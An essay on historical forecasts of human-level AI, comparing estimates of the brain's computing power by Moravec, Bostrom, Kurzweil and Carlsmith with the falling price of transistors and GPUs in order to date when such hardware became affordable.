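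The choice of text can distort the measurement too. ALPAC printed samples from four translation systems of the mid-1960s next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and remarked that the 1954 sentences were easier to read. A forecaster who plotted readability against time would have concluded that machine translation was getting worse. Hutchins points out that the comparison was unfair, because the 1954 system handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones had to translate unprepared scientific text.

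Alan Turing had suggested a test that needs no unit of measurement, the imitation game, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of about a billion binary digits would play it so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This forecast, which came before Good's first, combined a date and a hardware figure with a language threshold.

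The threshold is clear enough for people to check, but it depends heavily on who asks the questions and for how long. A machine that changes the subject cleverly might pass a five-minute test with an average person and fail within an hour against an expert. Machines could pass the short test decades before the long one, and Turing's argument does not determine which date a forecaster of human-level AI should use.

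### When the condition becomes the thing it should predict

The imitation game tests far more than language if the questions are hard enough and the conversation is long enough. The questioner can ask the machine to explain a proof, plan a budget or find the flaw in a legal contract. A machine that always answered as well as a capable person could already do nearly all intellectual work, at least the part that people can do by typing.

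Researchers later called a problem "AI-complete" if solving it fully would require human-level AI. Most accounts credit the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. It is modelled on "NP-complete", which computer scientists use for a family of problems so closely related that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Understanding language is a standard example of an AI-complete problem. Choosing the right meaning of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence takes knowledge about the sizes of objects. Other sentences take knowledge of medicine, law or jealousy, and people can write sentences about anything they can think about. A machine that understood all of them would need to know nearly everything people know and reason with it as well as they do.

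If this is right, full language understanding arrives together with human-level AI, so asking when machines will achieve one amounts to asking when they will achieve the other. Good came close to saying this when he joked that only an ultraintelligent machine might be able to design a canonical language.

The objection is probably too strong, even for a machine that fully understands language. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and understand a novel they could never have written. A machine might likewise understand everything it read without being able to do original research. But the gap between understanding work and producing it may be small, since a reader who follows a difficult proof has to fill in many of its steps.

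Understanding comes in degrees. Good mentioned the philosopher John Wisdom's point that we call an animal a cow if it has enough of the properties of a cow, although perhaps no single property is essential. We can treat understanding in the same way. A program might follow commands about toy blocks, give the gist of a foreign article, translate Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, carry out ordinary instructions on any subject, or withstand a week of questioning by experts. SHRDLU managed the first around 1970, decades before other programs could reliably handle Bar-Hillel's sentence. An early level can therefore come well before human-level AI and give some warning of it.

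Choosing a lower level of language understanding as the condition gives more warning of human-level AI but leaves more work to be done. An advantage of Good's choice, programming a computer in ordinary language, is that people would notice when it happened. But nobody in 1962 had the experience to judge whether human-level AI would follow within a year or take another fifty years.

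## How did later forecasters turn the brain's computing power into a date?

Good had a neuron count and a price per neuron, but he never said how fast the price was falling. From 1974 on, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power and charted the falling cost of computing to find the year when a machine that powerful would be affordable. Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later did the same with different numbers. The three men's brain estimates differ by up to a factor of 100,000, but most of their dates for the hardware fall between 2004 and 2030.

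### A million microprocessors

Moravec came to the question through robot vision. In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer judge distances by comparing two camera views, but the computer was far too slow to do it in real time. He disagreed with his adviser, John McCarthy, who believed that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that researchers lacked only a few theoretical breakthroughs.

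Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls his first estimate of how far computers fell short of the brain. He estimated how many switching operations the brain performs, compared them with switching in computer circuits, and concluded that matching the brain would take roughly a trillion (10^12) operations per second. AI researchers were using computers that performed about a million. He also charted the price of a transistor, which had fallen from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. Intel was by then selling a whole computer on a chip, and a million of those chips together might reach a trillion operations per second. Moravec thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years for a few billion dollars.

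Nobody paid for it, and by the end of the 1970s he was hoping instead for a supercomputer in about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely. He decided to redo the estimate more carefully and ask when the necessary computing power would be cheap.

### Scaling up the retina

The new estimate started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand it better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs do some of the same work. Moravec could therefore estimate how much computing would replace a retina, then multiply that amount by how many times larger the whole brain is.

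Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the steps. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina into the brain, and each carries signals about one small patch of the image. The signals indicate differences in brightness between neighbouring points, which mark an edge, or between one moment and the next, which mark movement. The retina processes about ten images per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

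1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

Moravec put the volume of the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. For the whole brain, this gives:

1 billion × 100,000 = 100 trillion (10^14) instructions per second

Moravec's figure of 100 trillion instructions per second allows only 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He granted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 times a second. His figure is for efficient programs that do the work of about a thousand neurons at once without imitating individual neurons.

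The weakest step is the multiplication by 100,000, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. In the 1980s Moravec multiplied by about 10,000 instead, which he says was based on the number of neurons, and got ten trillion (10^13) operations per second. But his 1998 figures, 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons in the brain, the ratio is 860 and the estimate drops to just under a trillion, close to his first estimate in 1974.

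The volume ratio is doubtful too. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Anatomists put the area of an adult's retina at about 11 square centimetres. At the same thickness, the brain would be about 2,700 times as large as the retina, and the estimate would be about 3 trillion.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, published by the journal, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained that Moravec hadn't tried to anticipate objections. Another commentator, Anders Sandberg, raised several, including that the volumes of such different tissues can't be compared. The retina is flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg preferred to count neurons. He thought the count showed that Moravec's figure was too small, but a lower ratio between brain and retina makes the figure too large.

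Moravec replied that volume was a much better guide to computing power than the number of neurons. Two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to get the most computing out of each unit of volume, however many neurons that took. He admitted that the retina was not typical of the brain and that his figure could be too high or too low. He would have used another part of the brain if he had known of one with a convincing computer equivalent.

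Moravec also checked his figure against chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips that did the work of a general computer running at 3 trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he counted the match as support. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. An estimate of 10 trillion instructions per second for the brain would have implied an efficiency of about a third, which is hard to rule out.

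### What did Moravec predict for 2010?

Moravec (1988), in *Mind Children*, expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, by about 2028. He wrote that if computing kept improving at the same rate, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. Some later critics have treated the 2010 date as a failed forecast of human-level AI, but others have objected that it applied only to hardware.

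Moravec's own writings support the second reading. He didn't expect anyone to use the supercomputer to produce an artificial human. In 1998 he explained that it would make no sense to tie up a rare $20 million machine to make one when millions of real humans were available. He thought machines with human abilities would be worth building when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected robots to reason like humans between 2030 and 2040.

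He was less consistent about the price. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec, 1998), he described the 1988 forecast as one about $10,000 computers in forty years. In 2004 he remembered it as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. The versions are compatible, because in 1991 he put the rate of improvement at a thousandfold every twenty years, or a doubling about every two years. At that rate, a machine that costs $1,000 in 2030 would cost $10,000 in about 2023 and $10 million in about 2003.

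By 1998 his estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times higher, but he still expected a $1,000 machine to match it in the 2020s. Computing power for a given price now seemed to be doubling every year. A 1997 personal computer could execute about 100 million instructions per second, a millionth of what he thought necessary, so it was about 20 doublings short. Those doublings would take until 2017 at one a year, 2027 at one every eighteen months, and 2037 at one every two years. He expected "humanlike competence" in such machines only after forty years, around 2038, roughly a decade after he expected the hardware.

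His forecast date moved later mostly because he assumed a smaller budget. If the "few billion dollars" of 1974 meant $3 billion, cutting the budget to $1,000 requires the price of computing to halve another 21.5 times, which takes 43 years at one halving every two years. Raising the estimate of the brain's computing power from one trillion to 100 trillion adds only about 13 years.

### Counting synapses

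Moravec's method estimates the brain's computing power from what a piece of the brain accomplishes. The main alternative is to count the signals that pass between neurons and assume a computer needs some number of operations for each.

Bostrom did this for his upper estimate. He took 100 billion neurons, 5,000 synapses on each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits of information per signal:

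10^11 × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher but might be far lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the background noise. He used Moravec's 10^14 as his lower estimate.

Sandberg's count came out in between. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns, each a group of around 100 neurons that acts as a unit. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are about 10^14 links. With 100 pulses per second on each link and one instruction per pulse, the total is 10^16 instructions per second. Moravec cared only about how much useful computing the brain does, so he did not think such counts very useful. The same number of switching events can produce a lot of useful computing or very little, depending on how the parts are arranged.

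Replacing Bostrom's 100 billion neurons with 86 billion hardly changes his total, which becomes 2.2 × 10^17. The firing rate matters far more. Averaged over the whole brain, neurons probably fire about once a second or less, because most are quiet most of the time. At one signal per second, Bostrom's method gives about 2 × 10^15, a hundredth of his figure.

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. Reaching 10^14, the lower estimate of the brain's computing power, would take about six doublings. Doubling times of 12 and 18 months gave him dates of 2004 and 2008. For the upper estimate he gave 2015 and 2024, which fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, a little over 17 doublings away. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

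These later dates rely on Moore's law for longer than Bostrom thought was safe. He wrote that it probably had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after 2012. He also saw a problem with using the lower estimate of 10^14 operations per second, which is enough only if a program's designers know how to replace a thousand neurons with something simpler. If they can't learn that without first building a whole artificial brain, the simplification will come too late to affect the date of the first one.

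Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more computing power. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to model a column of 10,000 neurons, including the flow of charged particles through their membranes. The model was meant to run in real time on a computer doing 22.8 trillion operations per second. Bostrom estimated that a whole brain would need about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, enough for roughly a million such columns, or 10 billion neurons. Simulating all 86 billion neurons in the brain would take nearly ten times as much.

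### Kurzweil's faster curve

Kurzweil, who had developed early machines for reading print and recognising speech, estimated the brain's computing power in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match this by about 2020. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16, based partly on Moravec's work on the retina. He used the top of the range to be cautious, and his date stayed at about 2020.

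Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of the brain's computing power is 200 times Moravec's. That alone should put his date at least seven years later, but his date is slightly earlier because he believed that the doubling time of computing power per dollar was shrinking and would keep shrinking. Armstrong and colleagues point out that he got this from a much broader law, which covers biological evolution and technology as well as computing. Moore's law is a key input to that law, but they find that its main support is Kurzweil's own expertise.

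### How far apart are the estimates?

Experts disagreed at least as much as these forecasters did. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) describes a 1992 workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than people generally believe, in which case computers might be short by a factor of ten billion.

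Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He sorted the estimates by method. One is to count what the brain's parts do, as Bostrom did. Carlsmith used 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 pulses per second and 1 to 100 FLOP for each pulse that reaches a synapse. Multiplied together, these give 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another method is to scale up from a part whose work machines can already do, as Moravec did with the retina. A third is to compare how much information passes between the parts of a brain and between the parts of a computer, though Carlsmith gave this less weight.

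Physics sets an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. It can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. He gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

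| Estimate | Operations per second | Method | Growth in computing for a fixed sum | When the hardware arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | switching operations | 100-fold per decade (transistors) | about 1984, for a few billion dollars |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | retina, scaled by neurons | 1,000-fold per 20 years | before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | retina, scaled by volume | doubling in about a year | 2020s, for $1,000 |
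| Bostrom, lower | 10^14 | Moravec's | doubling in 12 to 18 months | 2004 to 2008, top supercomputer |
| Bostrom, upper | 10^17 | synapses and firing rate | doubling in 12 to 18 months | 2015 to 2024, top supercomputer |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | connections and firing rate | doubling time keeps shrinking | about 2020, for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 | top of a range from several methods | doubling time keeps shrinking | about 2020, for $1,000 |
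| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10^15 probably enough | review of four methods | none | none |

The lowest and highest figures in the table are five orders of magnitude apart. That is between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 17 years if computing power doubles every year and 33 if it doubles every two years. The units also don't quite match, so differences of less than a factor of ten mean little. Moravec counted switching operations at first and computer instructions later, Bostrom treated each bit that crosses a synapse as an operation, and Carlsmith used FLOP/s.

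### What about the software?

An estimate of when computers will match the brain's power gives a date for human-level AI only with some assumption about software. Moravec argued that software would keep pace with hardware. His main evidence was that AI progressed slowly during a long period when its programs had only about a million instructions per second. As Bostrom quotes him, computing became cheaper over that period, but budgets shrank just as fast, and researchers went from $10 million computers in the mid-1960s to $1 million ones in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. When the power of ordinary machines began to rise in the 1990s, computers started to read text, recognise speech and drive cars across the country.

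Hanson objected that Moravec had chosen his examples from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers worked instead on problems that seemed to need a lot of knowledge, where faster computers might not help much. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. He did not show that the knowledge would accumulate as fast as hardware improved.

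Moravec then sketched a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a computer that runs 100 million instructions per second, human-level AI requires 100 trillion, and the cost of computing halves every year. They succeed in year 20, when their computers become fast enough. If the funders keep only 125 of the researchers and buy them computers eight times as powerful, AI could arrive in year 17, provided 125 people can make all the discoveries in time. With only ten researchers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error.

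Hanson called this only the start of a model, because it left out how many trials were needed and how the number of researchers affected them. If extra researchers never got in one another's way, he wrote, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec accepted that other obstacles would matter in extreme cases but maintained that, under existing conditions, computing power determined the pace of progress.

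Moravec's timetable for robots makes the same assumption. He expected four generations, about a decade apart, with minds like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human. He got the even spacing by matching each animal's brain to the rising power of computers. Good had also started from a lizard, but he expected the lizard to be the hard part. Moravec noted that evolution took 300 million years to get from tiny, insect-like ancestors to something like a lizard, and only 50 million to get from monkey to human. He suspected that his timetable was too optimistic in the short run and too cautious in the long run.

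Bostrom dated the software separately. His "wild guess" was that in fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for engineers to copy them. He based this on how flexible the cortex is. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. This suggested that the cortex relies on a few general learning rules, which would be easier to copy than a separate inborn design for every skill.

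With Bostrom's numbers, the later of the two dates is 2012 for the lower brain estimate and between 2015 and 2024 for the upper one. Allowing ten years for AI researchers to get the machines extends the range to 2034. Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could arrive within the "first third" of the century, which ends at about that time. He made this case without endorsing it, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

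Vinge also relied on the hardware trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. But he expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought machines would become self-aware only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He didn't estimate how long that would take.

Unlike Good, none of these forecasters made understanding language a separate condition. Moravec mentioned a 1992 speech program that could follow any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words, but only as an example of what faster computers could do. Recognising words is also much easier than understanding them. Bostrom expected a machine to learn as a child does, by interacting with adults. He concluded that a large cortex isn't enough, because whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people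 but no abstract language. He thought the missing ingredient might be simple, perhaps just an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships.

Kurzweil gave language a larger role than the other forecasters did. He expected scientists to scan the brain in enough detail to copy its methods, and he predicted that a machine would pass Turing's conversation test by 2029, about nine years after he expected $1,000 to buy the brain's computing power. But he used the test to recognise human-level AI, not as an earlier sign that it was close.

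## When did computing become cheap enough?

Good's own count of components implies that the hardware for a brain became affordable around 1969. The highest of the later estimates of the computing power a brain needs implies that a household won't be able to afford it until the late 2030s or the 2040s, even if prices keep falling at their recent rate. Lower estimates or larger budgets give dates in between.

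### Ten billion transistors

In May 1954, Texas Instruments announced a silicon transistor for $2.50. In its news release, quoted in the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 10th*, the company looked forward to electronic brains "approaching the human brain in scope and reliability". At that price, ten billion transistors would have cost $25 billion.

*Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, by the market researcher Hutcheson (2006), gives the average price of a transistor for each year from 1954 to 2006, calculated by dividing the semiconductor industry's sales by the number of transistors it made. The table shows some of these prices multiplied by ten billion, Good's figure for the number of neurons, and by ten trillion, which allows a thousand transistors per neuron. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

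| Year | One transistor | 10 billion transistors | 10 trillion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | $1.34 | $13.4 billion | $13.4 trillion |
| 1966 | $0.37 | $3.7 billion | $3.7 trillion |
| 1968 | $0.030 | $300 million | $300 billion |
| 1969 | $0.0086 | $86 million | $86 billion |
| 1970 | $0.0036 | $36 million | $36 billion |
| 1979 | $0.00045 | $4.5 million | $4.5 billion |
| 1989 | $0.000040 | $399,000 | $399 million |
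| 1991 | $0.000022 | $219,000 | $219 million |
| 1996 | $0.0000048 | $48,000 | $48 million |

Suppose, very generously, that one transistor can do the work of one neuron. The cost of ten billion transistors fell into Good's 1962 range of about $50 million to $5 billion in 1966, was below his central figure of $500 million by 1968, and fell below the whole range in 1970. It came within a millikeynes, or about $280 million, in 1969.

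Nobody could have bought them in 1966, because the whole industry made only about seven billion transistors that year. It made 24 billion the next year and 358 billion in 1969. The price fell so fast because manufacturers had begun to put many transistors on one chip. According to Hutcheson's figures, the average device cost about a dollar in both 1965 and 1970, but it contained 1.4 transistors in 1965 and 289 in 1970.

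At ten dollars a neuron, the price had to halve about 8.5 times before Good's machine would cost no more than a millikeynes. Between 1964 and 1970 the price of a transistor halved about that many times, or once every eight months. If artificial neurons had become cheaper at the same rate, they would have been cheap enough by 1970.

But ten dollars bought only seven transistors in 1964, and seven transistors can't do much of what a neuron does. With a thousand transistors per neuron, the machine's price came within Good's range in 1979, fell below his central figure in 1989 and came within the millikeynes in 1991. Allowing for inflation moves the last date to about 1987. The extra factor of a thousand therefore delays the millikeynes machine by about two decades. The delay would have been much shorter at the pace of the late 1960s, but from 1970 to 2006 the price halved only about every 2.3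 years.

The date also depends on the kind of component. Hutcheson also lists the price of one bit of computer memory, which a chip can store with a single transistor and a part that holds a charge. A millikeynes could buy ten trillion bits in 1985, six years before it could buy ten trillion average transistors. But a memory cell only stores a number, so its price underestimates the cost of an artificial neuron. The price of memory also rose by almost 80% between 1986 and 1988.

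All these sums leave out the cost of designing the machine, connecting its parts and supplying it with power. Good's figures cover only the components, so the sums show only when those became affordable.

### How fast has computing become cheaper?

Later forecasters needed to know the price of computing speed, which depends on how fast transistors work as well as on what they cost. *Trends in the cost of computing*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a study by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom of how many instructions per second a dollar bought. Growth slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, then sped up until the figure was rising tenfold every 3.5 years. At that rate it doubled in just over a year, close to the rate Moravec used in 1998.

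Since then, most of the cheapest computing has come from graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips were designed for computer games and do thousands of calculations at once. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, an organisation that measures trends in AI, found that the FLOP/s per dollar of GPUs doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for the GPUs that AI researchers used.

Any such figure depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three, but chips work much faster on shorter numbers. Scientists simulating the weather often need 64 bits, while AI programs usually need 16 or fewer. The brain estimates don't specify a precision, but neurons are noisy and Bostrom allowed only 5 bits per signal, so 16 bits are probably enough.

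*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 chips that Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, released for data centres between 2007 and 2025. The chips' top speed doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years in 32-bit. Release prices doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar doubled more slowly, roughly every 2.0 years at 16 bits and every 2.5 years at 32 bits.

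Progress in 64-bit arithmetic was much slower, and Nvidia's best chips have become slower at it since 2022. Customers who train AI systems have little use for 64-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia now uses the space on its chips for other work. A forecaster who counts only 64-bit operations would conclude that computing is hardly getting cheaper any more.

The newest measurement, also from Epoch AI, weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year, which is a doubling every 1.7 years (plausible range 1.4 to 2.3). Performance per dollar barely moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Because the data cover only three years and include just one such jump, they are a limited basis for a long-term forecast.

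The older source of progress, cheaper transistors, also shows signs of weakening. *Cost of transistors*, using figures from the chip company Marvell, shows that transistors used for calculation stopped getting cheaper with the generation of chips that appeared in 2014. The industry website SemiWiki still found average revenue per transistor falling by about 32% a year in 2019, but most of those transistors were in memory chips. GPUs have kept getting cheaper per operation partly because their designers found better ways to use the transistors and switched to numbers with fewer bits. They can't keep reducing the bits for long, since some chips already use 4-bit numbers.

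### Dating the brain estimates

A low estimate of the computing speed needed to match the brain is 10^13 FLOP/s, which Moravec used in 1988. A middle estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and a high one is 10^17 FLOP/s, Bostrom's upper estimate. These are speeds for running a human-level program, and training one may take far more computing.

Governments usually own the fastest computers. The TOP500 project has ranked the 500 fastest twice a year since 1993, based on how quickly each solves a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002, IBM's Roadrunner passed 10^15 in 2008, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. Each cost at least $100 million. The current record holder, a Chinese machine called LineShine, reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026), about 22 times the high estimate.

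A buyer with $10 million had to wait only a little longer. In 2003, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $5 million and reached 10^13 FLOP/s in the TOP500 test. In 2010, Nvidia sold a GPU for about $2,500 that could do 515 billion 64-bit operations per second. About 1,950 of these GPUs would have cost about $5 million and had a combined top speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, leaving $5 million for the rest of the machine. By 2020, forty of Nvidia's $199,000 AI computers could provide 10^17 FLOP/s for $8 million, but only in 16-bit arithmetic. In 2025, the same speed in 64-bit arithmetic still required almost $40 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

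A household could buy enough computing to meet the low estimate for under $10,000 around 2009, when four graphics cards costing less than $400 each could together exceed 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. By 2017 a single $699 card could do this, so a complete computer this fast cost about $1,000.

Rich hobbyists have only recently been able to afford the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so dividing its figure by 16 gives the number of 16-bit operations. By this calculation, 10^15 FLOP/s cost about $29,000 in early 2023 and about $11,000 at the end of 2025. The true price at 16 bits is probably a little higher, because some of the newest chips are disproportionately fast at 4 bits. Gaming cards are cheaper than data-centre chips. In 2022, six of the best gaming cards provided almost 10^15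 FLOP/s for $9,600, not including the computer to hold them.

The table gives the results, with Good's transistors for comparison. The transistor dates in the first column are the first years in which the industry made enough transistors. Dates after 2026 rest on the assumption that price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years.

| Hardware | At any price | About $10 million | About $10,000 | About $1,000 |
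|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion transistors | 1967 | 1975 | 1999 | 2006 |
| 10 trillion transistors | 1977 | 1999 | after 2006 | after 2006 |
| 10^13 FLOP/s (low) | 2002 (64-bit) | 2003 (64-bit) | 2009 (32-bit) | 2017 (32-bit) |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (middle) | 2008 (64-bit) | 2010 (64-bit) | 2022 to 2026 (16-bit) | about 2032 (16-bit) |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (high) | 2018 (64-bit) | 2020 (16-bit) | about 2037 (16-bit) | about 2043 (16-bit) |

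Most of the past dates could be wrong by two or three years, because some are based on the price of the chips alone and on their top speed rather than their measured speed. The projected dates are less certain. If the doubling time were 2.3 years, the computing power in the high estimate would cost more than $1,000 until about 2049.

The dates for the low and high brain estimates are 16 or 17 years apart for a government or a company, and more than 25 years apart for a household. In every case the high estimate is 10,000 times the low one, or about 13 doublings. Large buyers completed those doublings faster, partly because governments kept buying bigger machines and partly because the dates for the company switch from 64-bit to 16-bit arithmetic.

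The buyer's budget matters about as much. A government could have bought enough computing to meet the middle estimate in 2008, while a household with $1,000 will probably have to wait until about 2032. Governments and companies are only a year or two apart in the table, so the important question is whether human-level AI has to wait for a cheap machine. If one laboratory with one large computer can build it, the hardware was ready by 2020 on all three estimates. But Moravec thought progress depended on many researchers experimenting with their own machines. If he was right, the $10,000 column is the better guide, and on the high estimate the hardware is still more than a decade away.

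The largest companies now have more computing power than a brain is likely to need. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports Epoch AI's count of the chips in 96 large data centres, measured in H100 equivalents. One H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. The two biggest sites have the equivalent of 2.1 million H100s, or about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought a brain was unlikely to need more than 10^21. All 96 sites together have about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s, more than twice his estimate of the brain's physical limit.

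At the average price in late 2025, the chips for the two biggest sites would cost about $24 billion, roughly eight times Good's millikeynes adjusted for inflation.

### Why speed alone can mislead

A computer's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. Lux, an American machine that entered the TOP500 list in November 2026, does 3.17 × 10^17 operations per second at 64 bits and 4 × 10^19 at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The second figure is about 126 times the first. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years, choosing one figure over the other changes the estimated date by about 12 years. Advertisers prefer the faster figure. In 2025 Nvidia began selling a $3,999 desktop computer that it describes as capable of 10^15 operations per second, but only at 4 bits and only when half the numbers in certain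 calculations are zero.

Memory can slow a computer down even more. A processor fetches most of its numbers from separate memory chips. In the standard TOP500 test, it can use each number many times before fetching another, so it stays busy. TOP500 also publishes results from a harder test, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) benchmark, in which the processor uses each number only a few times and spends most of its time waiting for data.

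In November 2025, TOP500's *HPCG* (2025) listed El Capitan, then the world's fastest computer, at 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1% of its speed in the standard test. Fugaku, which was only seventh in the standard test, came second with 1.6 × 10^16 because its processors have unusually fast memory for their speed. LineShine now leads with 2.2 × 10^16. By this measure no supercomputer has reached the high brain estimate, and none reached the middle one until 2018, ten years later than in the table.

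Imitating a brain synapse by synapse would probably resemble the harder test. A brain stores the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it, but a computer would have to fetch that strength from memory each time a signal arrived, perhaps for a single multiplication. The kind of program Moravec had in mind, which does the work of many neurons without copying them, might get more use out of each number it fetches and so spend less time waiting for memory.

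The machine also needs enough memory to store the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. Carlsmith's lower count is 10^14, which would fill 100,000 gigabytes even at one byte per synapse. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and cost about $26,000 in 2025. One is fast enough for the middle estimate of the brain's computation, but storing the synapses would take 1,250 and cost more than $32 million. With newer 288-gigabyte chips, about 350 would be enough. Ordinary memory would cost less, but it is slower, so the processors would spend even longer waiting for data.

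Waiting for better chips helps less with memory than with speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the amount of memory on Nvidia's chips and the rate at which it delivers data doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. On the best chip of each year, memory per dollar grew by less than 6% a year, so a tenfold improvement would take about 40 years. Ordinary memory has improved faster per dollar, but AI Impacts (2020) found that its price had fallen by only about 15% a year since 2010. In 2026 AI companies bought so many components that other buyers struggled to get any memory.

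Spreading the work over hundreds of chips creates another bottleneck, which is the number of signals the chips have to exchange. The delay on each signal need not matter, because a chip can send one much faster than a neuron can. But if the program scatters connected neurons across different chips, most signals have to travel over links that carry far less data than a chip's own memory does. A designer can reduce this traffic by keeping closely connected neurons on the same chip, as the brain does by making most of its connections short. The size of the reduction depends on the brain's wiring and the program, so it can't be determined from a chip's price or top speed.

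## When did machines come to understand language, and did human-level AI follow?

Machines reached roughly human scores on the best-known language tests between 2018 and 2025. A laboratory with $10 million could afford enough computing to match the high estimate for the brain by 2020, so on most of these dates language was the later condition to be met. Some people say human-level AI followed in 2026, while others, who set a higher standard, say it has not arrived.

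### Translation

In 1962 Good proposed nearly perfect machine translation as the level of language ability to watch for. In March 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed "human parity" in translating news from Chinese into English, in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They had people rate translations of single sentences against the Chinese original, and the ratings didn't reliably distinguish the team's systems from human translators.

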